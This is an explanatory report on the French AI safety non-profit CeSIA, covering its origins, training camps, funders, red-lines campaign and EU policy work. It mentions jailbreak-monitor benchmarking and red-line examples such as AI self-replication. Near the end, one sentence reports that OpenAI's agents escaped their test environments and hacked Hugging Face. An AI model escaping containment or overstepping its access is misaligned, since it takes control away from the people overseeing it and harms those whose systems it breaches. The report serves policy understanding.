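# CeSIA in the French AI ecosystem: its partners, its dealings with the state and its opponents

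## How CeSIA grew out of EffiSciences, and who stands behind it

The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), or French Center for AI Safety, is a small non-profit in Paris. It works on AI safety, which aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems, whether through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Existential risk is the most extreme case, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, an engineer who also teaches at the École normale supérieure (ENS), has directed the centre since its creation in 2024.

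CeSIA described its activities in a launch post shortly before the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025. Its staff advise officials and teach university courses. They also contributed to the EU's Code of Practice, which explains how providers of general-purpose models (those that can do many kinds of task, like the ones behind ChatGPT) can comply with the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. CeSIA's technical research centres on BELLS, a benchmark that tests the monitoring software around a language model instead of the model itself. Every safeguard they tested detected less than 34.2% of the jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) in at least one set.

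The centre also tries to reach the public. CeSIA's *Scaling AI safety awareness via content creators* reports that its staff spent about twenty hours advising the French YouTuber Ego, whose video on AI risk then drew more than four million views. (When the video had three million views, CeSIA said it had reached almost a tenth of French YouTube users, which assumes that every view came from a different person in France.) CeSIA has since initiated the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asks governments to agree on AI uses and behaviours to prohibit everywhere. In July 2026 the Paris Peace Forum (2026) published a white paper on who funds research into AI misuse before the misuse occurs, drawing on a consultation it ran with CeSIA across ten countries.

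CeSIA chose Paris because Meta, Google DeepMind, Hugging Face, Mistral AI and OpenAI all have offices or research centres in France, and because the French government voiced serious reservations while the EU negotiated the AI Act. France also champions open development, including open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. CeSIA feared that this would put future systems within reach of many more people who might misuse them, and saw the coming summit as a chance to be heard. France also had no authority to evaluate the most advanced systems, as the Institut Montaigne complained in *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA*, while Britain, the United States and Singapore had all announced AI safety institutes by the end of 2023.

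### The student association and its AI safety unit

CeSIA grew out of EffiSciences, an association founded in January 2022. Its members wanted to turn scientific research towards what they saw as the most pressing problems of the century, and chose AI safety, biological risks and climate change. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, called EffiSciences a university student group when recommending an early grant of $9,600. By June 2023, EffiSciences had four employees and about twenty volunteers.

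Segerie led EffiSciences' AI safety unit, which focused on recruitment, from 2022 to 2024. In *Introducing EffiSciences AI Safety Unit*, Dana, Segerie and Berthet argued that many gifted students in France had not heard about the most dangerous AI risks, and that French universities already had a place for research on AI ethics but not on AI safety. So the unit taught, gave talks and organised hackathons. After a year, its leaders gave an unusually frank assessment of its work.

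They had reached about 700 students. They counted 43 people as highly engaged, whose time added up to 23 full-time jobs. The unit measured success in "counterfactual full-time equivalents", its own estimate of how much work people would do on AI safety in the coming months that they would not have done otherwise. This measure was generous, since it included people who were writing blog posts or still studying, but the differences between programmes are still informative. Two educational hackathons drew 150 students and cost about €12,000, and three participants became highly involved. Dana and colleagues concluded that they had spent too much time and money on them. Self-study groups of five fell apart once the students were on their own. A ten-day residential course called ML4Good (Machine Learning for Good) had 36 participants over two sessions, and 16 of them became highly involved. People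 who give up ten days are already keener than people who come to a hackathon, so the course does not account for the whole difference.

### ML4Good leaves home

At an ML4Good camp, two teachers and 16 to 20 trainees spend ten days together, usually in a rented lodge in the countryside. Early days include about seven hours of technical work. Trainees start with the basics of PyTorch, a programming library for machine learning, then build a transformer, the design behind today's language models, from scratch. Evenings are for talks and readings on AI risk, and the last days are for small projects. The organisers put the cost at about €900 per person. They kept the camp short because they thought its main value was in getting people started and that further study could come later.

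The format was easy to copy. A group in Lausanne that grew out of the first camp ran its own in February 2023, and EffiSciences helped three organisers, including Nia Gardner, set one up in Germany. A Brazilian edition followed in July 2024. By the time of its launch post, CeSIA counted more than ten camps, some with money from Erasmus+, the European Commission's education programme. It was then moving ML4Good into a separate organisation, with Gardner as executive director and a target of ten camps a year. In his 2026 CV, Segerie puts the total at more than twenty.

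He also names some places where alumni now work: the EU AI Office, which oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models; LawZero, the research non-profit of the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio; the research training programme MATS; the GPAI Policy Lab; Seldon Lab; and Mistral AI, the French model developer. He claims more broadly that hundreds of professionals have moved into AI safety careers through CeSIA and ML4Good, but gives no breakdown by job or year. The list of employers is firmer evidence, though it does not show how many alumni each took on.

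### The university courses and the Atlas

The unit's other lasting product was the Turing Seminar, a course of ten two-hour sessions that Segerie began teaching in 2022 at ENS Ulm and in the MVA, a master's programme in AI at ENS Paris-Saclay. Students earn credit for it. The seminar was disappointing as a recruiting tool. Of the first 40 students, five wanted to go further and two agreed to teach the course the next year. Dana and colleagues blamed a shortage of relevant internships in France, and valued the seminar mainly for the standing it gave them with universities. It is a little uncertain whether the course was the first of its kind. CeSIA called it the first such course in continental Europe, but put a question mark after the claim. Segerie calls it the first in the EU in his CV, without a question mark.

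The seminar led to a free online textbook, the *AI Safety Atlas*. *AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024) covers the subject in nine chapters, from the growth of AI capabilities through governance to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Markov Grey, its main author, had written scripts for AI safety videos, and in early 2025 was the only person working on it full time. According to the project's page on Manifund, an American crowdfunding site, more than 400 students used the text within six months, and adoption was "largely organic". However, the same page attributes about 250 readers a year to ML4Good and about 100 to the two ENS schools, so some three quarters of the students whom the project could place were in courses that Segerie had founded. The outside users were a European study programme with about 80 students and a group at the University of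 British Columbia with 30 to 50. Both used the text for a second round, which is a better sign of its quality than the total number of students.

### From unit to centre

The sources give different dates for the start of CeSIA. CeSIA's launch post gives March 2024. The CeSIA funding page from the same year gives May 2024 and names EffiSciences as the founder. Variengien, the co-founder who led the BELLS project, dates his work at CeSIA from December 2023. These dates probably mark different steps in a gradual separation from EffiSciences, in which a few people planned the centre over the winter, started it in the spring and announced it a little later.

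CeSIA separated legally from EffiSciences later still. Florent Berthet, who then ran EffiSciences and later became CeSIA's head of operations, told a prospective donor on the funding page to give to EffiSciences because CeSIA was not yet a registered non-profit. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, an American body that advises large donors, lists EffiSciences as the recipient of CeSIA's grant in 2024 and CeSIA itself as the recipient in 2026.

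### Board, advisers and neighbours

At its launch, CeSIA announced a board that included Alix Pham of the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva group that works with the United Nations; Jonathan Claybrough of the European Network for AI Safety, which connects people and local groups; and Milo Rignell of LightOn, a Paris company that builds language models for businesses. CeSIA's advisers were Claire Boine of Successif, which helps professionals move into AI safety careers; Fabien Roger, a researcher at the American developer Anthropic; and Siméon Campos of SaferAI. Vincent Corruble, an associate professor at Sorbonne University and a regular visitor at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, became scientific director.

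Nearly all of these people already worked on AI safety or governance. This gave the new organisation quick access to expertise and other groups, but few people from the rest of French science or business. The policy staff have wider experience. Charles Martinet, the head of policy, has worked at France's economy ministry and the European Parliament, according to the OECD's *Charles Martinet* profile, and is also a researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Variengien moved in the opposite direction. He left in July 2024 and spent eight months in the AI safety unit of the EU AI Office, preparing to enforce the AI Act.

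Campos is CeSIA's closest link to another French group, SaferAI. He co-founded EffiSciences, helped with the unit's 2023 review and then went on to SaferAI, which specialises in risk management. SaferAI rates how well the leading developers handle the dangers of their models and works on technical standards, while CeSIA does more teaching and public campaigning. The two groups share an adviser and an origin, but CeSIA's launch post mentions no joint project.

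Pause IA, the French branch of the international PauseAI movement, is a volunteer campaign that wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems until someone can show they are safe. CeSIA does not list it as a partner in its launch post or its funding appeals, though their aims overlap. In a May 2026 recruitment post, CeSIA gave itself 18 months to build the institutional capacity to replace AI companies' voluntary commitments with binding ones. The post cited an OpinionWay poll, commissioned by CeSIA, in which 42% of French people wanted to pause or significantly slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. CeSIA used those figures to argue for enforceable limits on risk, a much more modest demand than a general halt.

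### Who pays

CeSIA depends heavily on foreign philanthropy. At its launch, it thanked Effektiv Spenden, a German donation platform; the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund; Longview Philanthropy; the Survival and Flourishing Fund; and an unnamed new Swedish foundation. Ryan Kidd, a director of MATS, paid for much of the textbook through Manifund, and Open Philanthropy also supported it. The only public money on the list was the Erasmus+ funding for ML4Good. No French foundation, company or ministry is on the list, but CeSIA left out its smaller donors, and individuals could give through a French donation site.

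Only one of these funders publishes enough to follow the money from year to year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has recommended these sums for CeSIA and for three organisations close to it, the third being The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit that co-organised the Red Lines call:

| Year | CeSIA | SaferAI | The Future Society | Simon Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $48,000 | $95,000 | $97,000 | $364,000 |
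| 2025 | none listed | $200,000 + $111,000 matching | $336,000 | $400,000 |
| 2026 | $145,000 + $53,000 matching | none listed | $319,000 + $150,000 matching | $143,000 + $138,000 matching |

According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), a matching pledge pays out only as other donors give. CeSIA's money in this table comes from the Estonian investor Jaan Tallinn, who also funds the other three organisations. CeSIA and the organisations that advise it and campaign beside it therefore get some of their money from the same donors, and several of them would lose funding at once if a few donors changed their minds.

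CeSIA is small, so funding gaps matter. In 2024 it budgeted about $338,000 for a year and had raised $150,000. In late 2025 it published an appeal, *From Nobel Signatures to Binding Red Lines*, for at least $150,000 to fund its diplomatic work through the first half of 2026 while it finalised larger grants. With thirty days left on the appeal, nobody had pledged anything.

### Seven people, three tracks

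The centre has not grown since its launch. Its launch post listed eight employees, three freelancers and numerous volunteers, and Segerie puts the team at seven in 2026. He may be counting differently, and some work left with ML4Good when it became its own organisation. In May 2026 CeSIA was recruiting three more people.

Neel Nanda, a well-known interpretability researcher, asked in a comment on the 2024 funding page why such a small, new organisation was taking on advocacy, research and training at once, and how worried its founders were about spreading themselves too thin. Berthet conceded that they might have to narrow their focus, but said they wanted to try several approaches first and drop the weaker ones. He argued that training already ran smoothly after two years at EffiSciences and supplied volunteers, of whom CeSIA had more than fifteen. The research consisted of one project,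 BELLS, which he said needed few people and helped CeSIA gain access to public institutions. For advocacy, public outreach had half a staff position and three or four volunteers, and policy work was on hold until someone was hired.

That thin part has since become the core of CeSIA's work. Segerie now describes three tracks: French policy and the G7, the application of the AI Act in Europe, and an international agreement on red lines. CeSIA's 2026 recruitment post, *How to prevent AI's 2008 moment*, advertised jobs in policy analysis, communications and operations, but none in research or teaching. The centre's work has narrowed, though Segerie still teaches and the Atlas continues. But the new tracks still range from French ministries to the United Nations, so Nanda's worry about a small team spread too thin applies to them as well.

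## The red lines campaign with The Future Society and CHAI

CeSIA's best-known international project is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter published on 22 September 2025. The signatories asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, meaning worldwide prohibitions, by the end of 2026. CeSIA led the campaign with The Future Society, founded in 2014. The third co-organiser was the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at UC Berkeley founded by the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

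### From scientists' meetings to the United Nations

The idea of red lines for AI is older than CeSIA. In October 2023 Russell and three other scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety. The research non-profit FAR.AI ran the meeting with CHAI and the Ditchley Foundation, according to its *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Participants at the second dialogue, in Beijing, called for red lines in AI development. They included Bengio, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). Russell, Bengio, Yao, Zhang and Hinton all later signed the Global Call.

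CeSIA met Bengio and Russell in Paris at the time of the February 2025 AI Action Summit, when both gave keynotes at an AI safety symposium. Segerie describes CeSIA as a co-organiser. Sorbonne Université names Vincent Corruble as the organiser and CeSIA as one of three supporters, but the difference is small because Corruble is also CeSIA's scientific director. Bengio spoke about the precautionary principle and Russell about what happens if AI research succeeds. No talk had "red lines" in its title, so any support the idea of a campaign won that day probably came through conversation. CeSIA's team worked on the call after the summit. Some of them expected to finish in ten days, but it took seven months.

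Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel Peace laureate, announced the call at the UN's high-level meeting for its 80th anniversary. The organisers' press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), lists 20 partner organisations besides the three co-organisers. Three days after the announcement, Segerie discussed red lines on a panel at UN headquarters with Niki Iliadis, The Future Society's director of global AI governance. Communications of the ACM covered the event in *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly*. Bengio also told the Security Council about the call that week. These appearances drew attention to the campaign but did not commit any government to action.

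### What each organiser contributed

The website of the Global Call for AI Red Lines lists Segerie and Iliadis as lead organisers and Mark Nitzberg, CHAI's executive director, as an organiser. CeSIA initiated the campaign, and its head of editorial, Arthur Grimonpont, wrote the first draft of the long Q&A that accompanies the letter. Iliadis was among those who revised it.

The Future Society knew the UN and the conference circuit much better than CeSIA did. One of its staff, Anoush Tatevossian, used to work for the UN and advises CeSIA on its diplomacy. The Future Society's co-founders, Nicolas Miailhe and Cyrus Hodes, started AI Safety Connect, the event series that hosted the panel in New York. The Future Society also runs the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and the rule of law, and devoted half a day of the December 2025 conference to red lines and AI incidents.

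It also had strong French links. Miailhe runs PRISM Eval, a French start-up that tests AI models, and spoke on the panel at the Sorbonne symposium. In autumn 2024, The Future Society helped run a public consultation for the Paris summit with the AI & Society Institute at ENS-PSL, Sciences Po, the French Digital Council and the civic platform Make.org. The consultation was open from 18 September to 15 November, according to Make.org's page *AI and Democracy*. Two hundred experts and more than 10,000 citizens took part, and The Future Society led the expert side. Its *Citizens and Experts Unite* lists five resulting priorities, including shared safety standards with clear thresholds for oversight.

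Segerie says that the final report cited CeSIA 11 times. The Future Society, which ran the expert part of the exercise, evidently knew CeSIA's work before the two campaigned together. But the citations are weak evidence of wider influence, because The Future Society later became CeSIA's partner and Segerie does not say which of CeSIA's ideas the report adopted.

CHAI's practical contribution is less clear. Russell supported the campaign publicly by signing the letter and providing a quotation for the press release, and Nitzberg helped to organise it. Nitzberg is also interim executive director of IASEAI, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose conference later hosted a red lines workshop. The public record does not show what else CHAI did, and the website now lists only CeSIA and The Future Society as managers of the campaign.

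### Who signed

The organisers have published different totals as the list has grown:

| Date | Individuals | Prize winners | Former leaders and ministers | Organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 200+ | 10 Nobel | 9 | 70 |
| December 2025 | not given | 12 Nobel | 10 | 90+ |
| Mid-2026 | 300+ | 15 Nobel or Turing | 11 | 90+ |

The last figure for prize winners includes the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, so it does not mean that three more Nobel laureates had signed. Judging by the names on the website, the organisers seem to reach 15 by starting with nine people who won a Nobel Prize themselves, including the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Daron Acemoglu. Three more had a part in a peace prize that went to an organisation, such as the French climate scientist Jean Jouzel, a former vice-chair of the UN's climate panel. The other three are Turing winners without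 a Nobel. CeSIA's December funding appeal also mentioned "10 former heads of state", but only four people on the published list have led a country: Mary Robinson of Ireland, Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia, Francisco Sagasti of Peru and Enrico Letta of Italy. Most of the others were ministers.

The list of signatories is still unusually broad for an AI safety campaign. It includes the head of Reporters Without Borders, the writer Stephen Fry and several prominent Chinese academics. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed, as did senior staff at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their employers did not, but the Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation, and PauseAI and ML4Good also signed.

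### What the letter demands and what it leaves open

The letter is about 200 words long. Its signatories warn of engineered pandemics, mass unemployment, large-scale manipulation and the loss of meaningful human control. They want red lines in operation by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", and want them to build on AI companies' voluntary commitments.

At the Seoul summit in 2024, leading developers pledged to define the risks they would find intolerable, but each company chooses its own threshold. CeSIA gives the example of AI that speeds up AI research, for which OpenAI's threshold is a fivefold acceleration and Anthropic's is a twofold one. Some developers have no threshold. CeSIA argues for common rules because, under this system, a company that stops early falls behind those that continue. A common limit would remove that disadvantage.

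The letter does not specify any red lines. The organisers give examples on their website but say that they endorse none of them and leave the choice to scientists and diplomats. Some examples are uses of AI, such as letting it decide whether to launch nuclear weapons or using it for social scoring. Others are behaviours of AI systems, such as copying themselves without human authorisation. The letter also does not specify which countries must join, who would inspect AI companies or what the penalties would be. On the website, the organisers suggest a treaty enforced by national regulators, with an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

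### The missing word

Some of the campaign's natural allies were disappointed that the letter does not mention human extinction, which is often the main worry of people concerned about AI safety. The organisers replied that they had hesitated over the word and left it out because most of the former leaders and organisations would have refused to sign. They wrote instead about losing "meaningful human control". Loss of control would come before most of the worst outcomes, including extinction, and early signatories had told them that policymakers would find it more concrete.

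This defence is reasonable, because a former president can support human control of AI without taking a position on whether AI might kill everyone. Nobody can check how many signatories would have refused the other wording, but the list extends well beyond the people who usually sign such statements. Because the wording is broad, however, the number of signatures is weak evidence of support for any particular ban.

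Other supporters asked why the examples left out superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The organisers answered that a red line on self-improvement would stop its precursors. But AI companies already use their models to write code and evaluate other models, and a rule that only requires human approval might change little if someone approves whatever the AI proposes. This objection is harder to answer because it concerns the content of a rule rather than its presentation.

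### Turning a slogan into rules

The campaign's later work has largely tried to fill these gaps. The most careful treatment is *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site that Segerie lists as joint work with Russell. It carries a disclaimer that the opinions are not the OECD's. The article proposes that experts first describe clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable behaviour, then use individual cases to narrow the grey area between them. Self-replication suits this method because it consists of identifiable actions. "Power-seeking" is much harder to handle this way, since a system might gather computing resources to finish a harmless task.

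Once a line is clear, developers would have to prove before release that their system will not cross it, as the operator of a nuclear plant must prove that a meltdown is extremely unlikely. According to the article, developers probably could not prove this for today's language models, because nobody understands the models' internal workings well enough and users keep finding ways around their safeguards. Developers would then have to redesign their systems. Applied strictly, this standard could keep current models off the market, a far more demanding policy than most readers would infer from the letter.

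Experts at the Athens Roundtable, which met in London on 4 December 2025, ran into similar difficulties. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) records a closed session with 76 experts from 16 countries, including staff of AI companies and national safety institutes. The participants' ideas included bans on models that update themselves in real time and on hidden communication between AI systems. Participants pointed out that AI-driven self-improvement had already begun, so any limit would look arbitrary. They also expected governments to claim national security exemptions, and thought the United States and China would have to agree before there could be a universal red line on loss of control. The Future Society notes that participants did not all agree on the proposals.

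The organisers are more optimistic on their website. They count six workshops in five countries within six months, and report that the same six areas of risk "surfaced independently" at each: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the campaign helped to convene the workshops and had already published most of the six areas as examples at its launch. The London session also produced two others, critical infrastructure and human rights.

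### Delhi, UNESCO and the AI companies

In February 2026 CeSIA co-organised a workshop in Delhi alongside the India AI Impact Summit, the fourth in the series of international AI summits. According to Segerie, participants included officials from the EU, Japan, Singapore, Brazil, Denmark, Canada and UNESCO. The organisers had hoped that states would endorse a first set of red lines at the summit. Instead, the summit produced a declaration that uses the word "voluntary" 15 times, according to CeSIA's *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*. CeSIA partly blamed the US government, which had rejected global governance of AI outright. It took some comfort that 145 professors in Germany demanded binding safety rules and an agreement with red lines the same week.

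The IASEAI conference took place at UNESCO's Paris headquarters that month. Segerie reports that participants in the red lines workshop there reached consensus on the "political bottlenecks" to an agreement. UNESCO's network of academics and civil society groups now has a subgroup on red lines.

CeSIA has also approached the companies directly. In October 2024 it held a pilot workshop with ten participants, some from leading AI developers. The participants agreed that the companies' thresholds needed harmonising. In March 2026 it organised a larger meeting in London with FAR.AI, attended by staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers. One reason for the meeting, according to CeSIA's *L'enfer est pavé de bonnes inventions* (2026), was Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment not to train or deploy models without safety guarantees. The participants compared their thresholds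 and discussed bringing them closer. Segerie does not claim that any company changed its threshold as a result.

Other partners have worked on what an agreement might contain. CeSIA and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published a report in 2025 on how several countries might develop advanced AI together. Bengio co-wrote it, and the initiative's director, Robert Trager, signed the Global Call. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model treaty in summer 2026 after consulting more than 25 specialists. CeSIA worked on the treaty's prohibitions, which cover autonomous cyberweapons, help with weapons of mass destruction and attempts to circumvent human control. The treaty provides some of the detail missing from the original letter, but it does not bind any government.

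### What the UN submissions show

CeSIA also analysed all 1,534 submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. CeSIA's *Attachez vos ceintures* reports that 73% cited safety and nine in ten proposed at least one governance measure. Binding instruments were more popular than voluntary ones, even among companies. CeSIA has put every submission and supporting quotation online, so readers can check its classification. However, people who write to the UN about AI governance are more likely than most to want it, and a submission that cites safety does not necessarily support a ban.

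There is better evidence that the term "red lines" has spread. Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) announced that the organisation would call for red lines in Geneva, and participants at a civil society meeting there also pressed for them, according to Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together*. But Global Partners Digital wants to prohibit AI that threatens human rights, and its red lines may differ from those wanted by people who fear losing control of AI.

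### The end-of-2026 deadline

The campaign will almost certainly miss its deadline. Its organisers were never really planning to have working rules by then. The plan on their website is to secure a UN resolution or a ministerial statement by the end of 2026 that would open negotiations. The highest of the seven levels of success in CeSIA's funding appeal is also a UN resolution to start talks. CeSIA had hoped for a General Assembly resolution on red lines in September 2026.

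AI came up in 128 of 194 speeches at the General Assembly that month, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The Security Council also held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, and the United States and China had a narrow deal on AI incidents. The campaign may have contributed to governments' interest in AI, but a more obvious cause is that in July OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and hacked the platform Hugging Face.

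Interest has not produced agreement on rules. At the Security Council, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that on 25 November a UN committee approved a much milder text, which would affirm the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI, by 79 votes to 57 with 47 abstentions, over American and EU objections. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that a day earlier the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year. Even if they meet that deadline, the framework could arrive almost a year after the date in the letter.

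## CeSIA, the French state and European rules

CeSIA works under a government that has spent most of the past three years trying to speed up AI. French ministers do not deny that the technology is dangerous, and they talked about the dangers much more in 2026. But they also see France as dependent on American and Chinese models, and they have based most of their decisions on that.

### The case for speed

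In November 2023, late in the negotiations over the AI Act, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for foundation models, the large models on which companies build other products. The three governments preferred codes of conduct, initially without penalties. They got only part of what they wanted. The final law imposes binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, but exempts open-source models from some of the paperwork unless they pose what the law calls systemic risks.

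President Emmanuel Macron took a similar line at the Paris summit in February 2025. "We are back in the race," he said, as the New York Times reported in *Macron Pitches Lighter Regulation to Fuel A.I. Boom in Europe* (2025). He also promised that France would accelerate. Investors announced €109 billion for infrastructure projects in France, according to Science|Business.

The summit achieved less politically. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports that fifty-eight countries, including China, signed a declaration calling for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, but the United States and Britain did not. A summit report on the website of the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, contrasts the long scientific report on AI safety led by Yoshua Bengio with the summit's approach to security, which "looked to tools not rules".

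Sovereignty is probably the government's best argument. In November 2025 Macron told a Paris conference that Europe had to "stop being naïve" and support its own AI systems. *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* (Imperatrice, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the government began giving all civil servants tools based on a French model and barred them from using ChatGPT. The argument became harder to dismiss that year. The United States imposed controls on its most advanced models, and at the G7 summit in June Macron had to ask it to share them, according to SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI*. If the United States refuses, a country without strong models of its own has few alternatives.

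Ministers made the economic argument in the French government's *Présidence française du G7 filière numérique* (2026), a press dossier for a meeting of G7 digital ministers. They cited experiments in which AI raised productivity by about 25 to 40% on cognitive tasks and by about 15% across a business unit. They argued that small firms miss out mainly because they do not know where AI would help them.

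The same dossier defends open models on the grounds that open release cuts development costs, lets scientists reproduce each other's work and gives poorer companies and public bodies access to the technology. The ministers wanted the G7 to agree on what counts as an open-source model, so that companies could not misuse the label. They acknowledged security objections but called the risks "supposed".

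CeSIA takes those risks more seriously. Besides misuse, it worries that AI systems might one day copy themselves from machine to machine and that no one could recall them. In July 2026 it pointed to Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that performed nearly as well as the best American models. Moonshot published no safety evaluation. Both sides can cite this example, since it also suggests that French restraint would not keep such models off the internet.

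### The Digital Omnibus

France also backed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. For systems that the AI Act treats as high-risk because people use them in policing, justice, biometrics or elections, the Commission wanted to move the compliance deadline from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as aircraft and industrial machines, the new deadline would be August 2028. The package would also let providers decide for themselves that a system was not high-risk, without recording that decision in the EU's public database.

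The Commission said the changes would save companies billions of euros. It also argued that the technical standards were late, and that companies could hardly comply with standards that did not exist. CeSIA's *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?* replied that Article 41 of the Act already let the Commission write provisional "common specifications" to fill such a gap. This is a good objection to the claim that delay was unavoidable, though companies might have had to adapt twice under provisional rules.

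In May 2026, with the package on its way to adoption, CeSIA described the delay as nearly two years, but it is sixteen months for policing, justice and the other sensitive uses. The Omnibus did not change the date on which the Commission could start enforcing the rules for general-purpose models, which matter more for the extreme risks that CeSIA was founded to prevent. CeSIA's stronger worry was that companies, having won one delay, would ask for more.

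### CeSIA's replies

CeSIA gave its fullest answer to the case against regulation in July 2026, a few days before those enforcement powers took effect. It first argued that the AI Act cannot be slowing adoption, because the Act imposes nothing on users and applies only to a handful of leading providers. The claim is roughly right for the rules on systemic risk. The government's productivity figures come from businesses that use AI, and requiring OpenAI to test its models does not stop a small French firm from using them.

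But the claim is wrong for the Act as a whole. A police force or an employer that uses a high-risk system has legal duties, and a small company that builds one has many more. France helped to postpone these rules through the Omnibus. CeSIA therefore defends one part of the law well, but its defence of these rules is much weaker.

Its second point was that the AI Act did not exist when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and that the Commission could not fine anyone under the rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. American companies that sell in Europe have to follow the same rules as European ones. Critics could answer that the Commission published its first draft in 2021 and that investors react to laws they expect. Still, a draft law is unlikely to explain such a large gap in money and computing power between Europe and the United States. CeSIA's chronology does not show whether the law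 will make it harder for Europe to catch up now.

The third reply was an analogy with aviation. The European standard for large aircraft, CS-25, runs to 1,389 pages. Any failure that could bring down the plane must have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour, or less than once in 114,000 years of continuous flight. Manufacturers must also fit cockpit doors that withstand gunfire. The EU's aviation safety agency checks all this, and its own pilots take part in the test flights. AI developers, by contrast, assess their own models against limits they chose themselves. CeSIA concludes that aviation grew because of its safety standards.

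The comparison shows that an industry can thrive under very strict rules, but it is less clear that the rules were the cause. Two differences between aviation and AI support the government's position. Nobody can yet estimate how often a language model will fail, as engineers can for an aircraft part. Certification is also expensive, which is harder on newcomers than on established manufacturers, and most French AI developers are newcomers.

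CeSIA's position on sovereignty goes beyond defending the AI Act. It helped write a blueprint for multinational AI development, circulated by the Paris Peace Forum (2025), which proposes that middle-sized powers pool their computing infrastructure, data and talent. CeSIA presents this as a way for such countries to compete with China and the United States again while developing AI more ethically. The proposal is in line with much of Macron's diagnosis, and it gives CeSIA something to offer officials who would stop listening to a group that only asked them to slow down.

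### Brussels: drafting, then evaluating

CeSIA has its most formal role at EU level. According to Segerie, it contributed to all three rounds of drafting for the Code of Practice, and the final draft included some of its recommendations word for word, though he does not say which. About a thousand organisations and experts took part, and many of those who worked on safety asked for similar things, so it is hard to tell how much CeSIA's involvement changed the Code.

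The evaluation contract is firmer evidence of CeSIA's standing. From 2026 to 2028 CeSIA is part of a consortium that evaluates harmful manipulation for the EU AI Office. Harmful manipulation is one of the four systemic risks that the Code lists for providers to examine, along with cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other consortium members are Apart Research, which runs research hackathons and fellowships in AI safety; Transluce, an American non-profit laboratory that builds tools for studying AI models; and EquiStamp, a company that specialises in evaluations.

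CeSIA mainly does the risk modelling, which means setting out the steps by which a model's abilities could lead to real harm and estimating how likely and how serious each step is. For manipulation, a test might find that a model can change people's minds in a conversation. A risk model would then have to cover who might use that ability, how many people they could reach, and whether the effect would last long enough to matter. Without this work, the AI Office would have no good way to judge whether a test score is a cause for concern.

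Meanwhile CeSIA was publicly pressing the Commission, which includes the AI Office. On 9 July 2026, CeSIA and six other European organisations sent an open letter to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, asking the Commission to diligently apply the rules the EU had already written. CeSIA did not name the other organisations in its newsletter. The letter's supporters included Bengio, Stuart Russell and Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who had helped steer the AI Act through Parliament.

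On 2 August the European Commission gained the power to demand documents from providers of general-purpose AI models, have the models evaluated and order changes. As a last resort, it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. CeSIA doubted that the Commission would use these powers against American companies, because it had been slow to punish digital platforms and had imposed weak sanctions.

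CeSIA's roles as evaluator and campaigner are in some tension. An evaluator should be ready to report that a model is safer than expected, and AI companies may suspect that a campaigner has already made up its mind. The consortium's other members and the contract's narrow subject reduce this problem. A group that depends on the AI Office for work may also find it harder to criticise the Commission, though the July letter suggests that CeSIA was still willing to do so.

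### Paris: access without a seat

In Paris, CeSIA has relied on contacts with institutions. Before the 2025 summit it ran the Turing Dialogues, a series of round tables that included the data protection authority CNIL, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the national testing laboratory LNE, the OECD, Mozilla and Mistral AI. CeSIA's staff then presented AI risks at the headquarters of many of these organisations. The presentations generally covered failures already demonstrated and left out more theoretical arguments about the goals a superintelligent machine might have. This was a sensible choice for an audience of regulators, who are used to dealing with faults in actual products.

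Segerie has also spoken twice at the French Senate, including in front of the minister for AI. He lists these as presentations, which carry less weight than evidence to a parliamentary inquiry. He mentions no bill or amendment that resulted from them.

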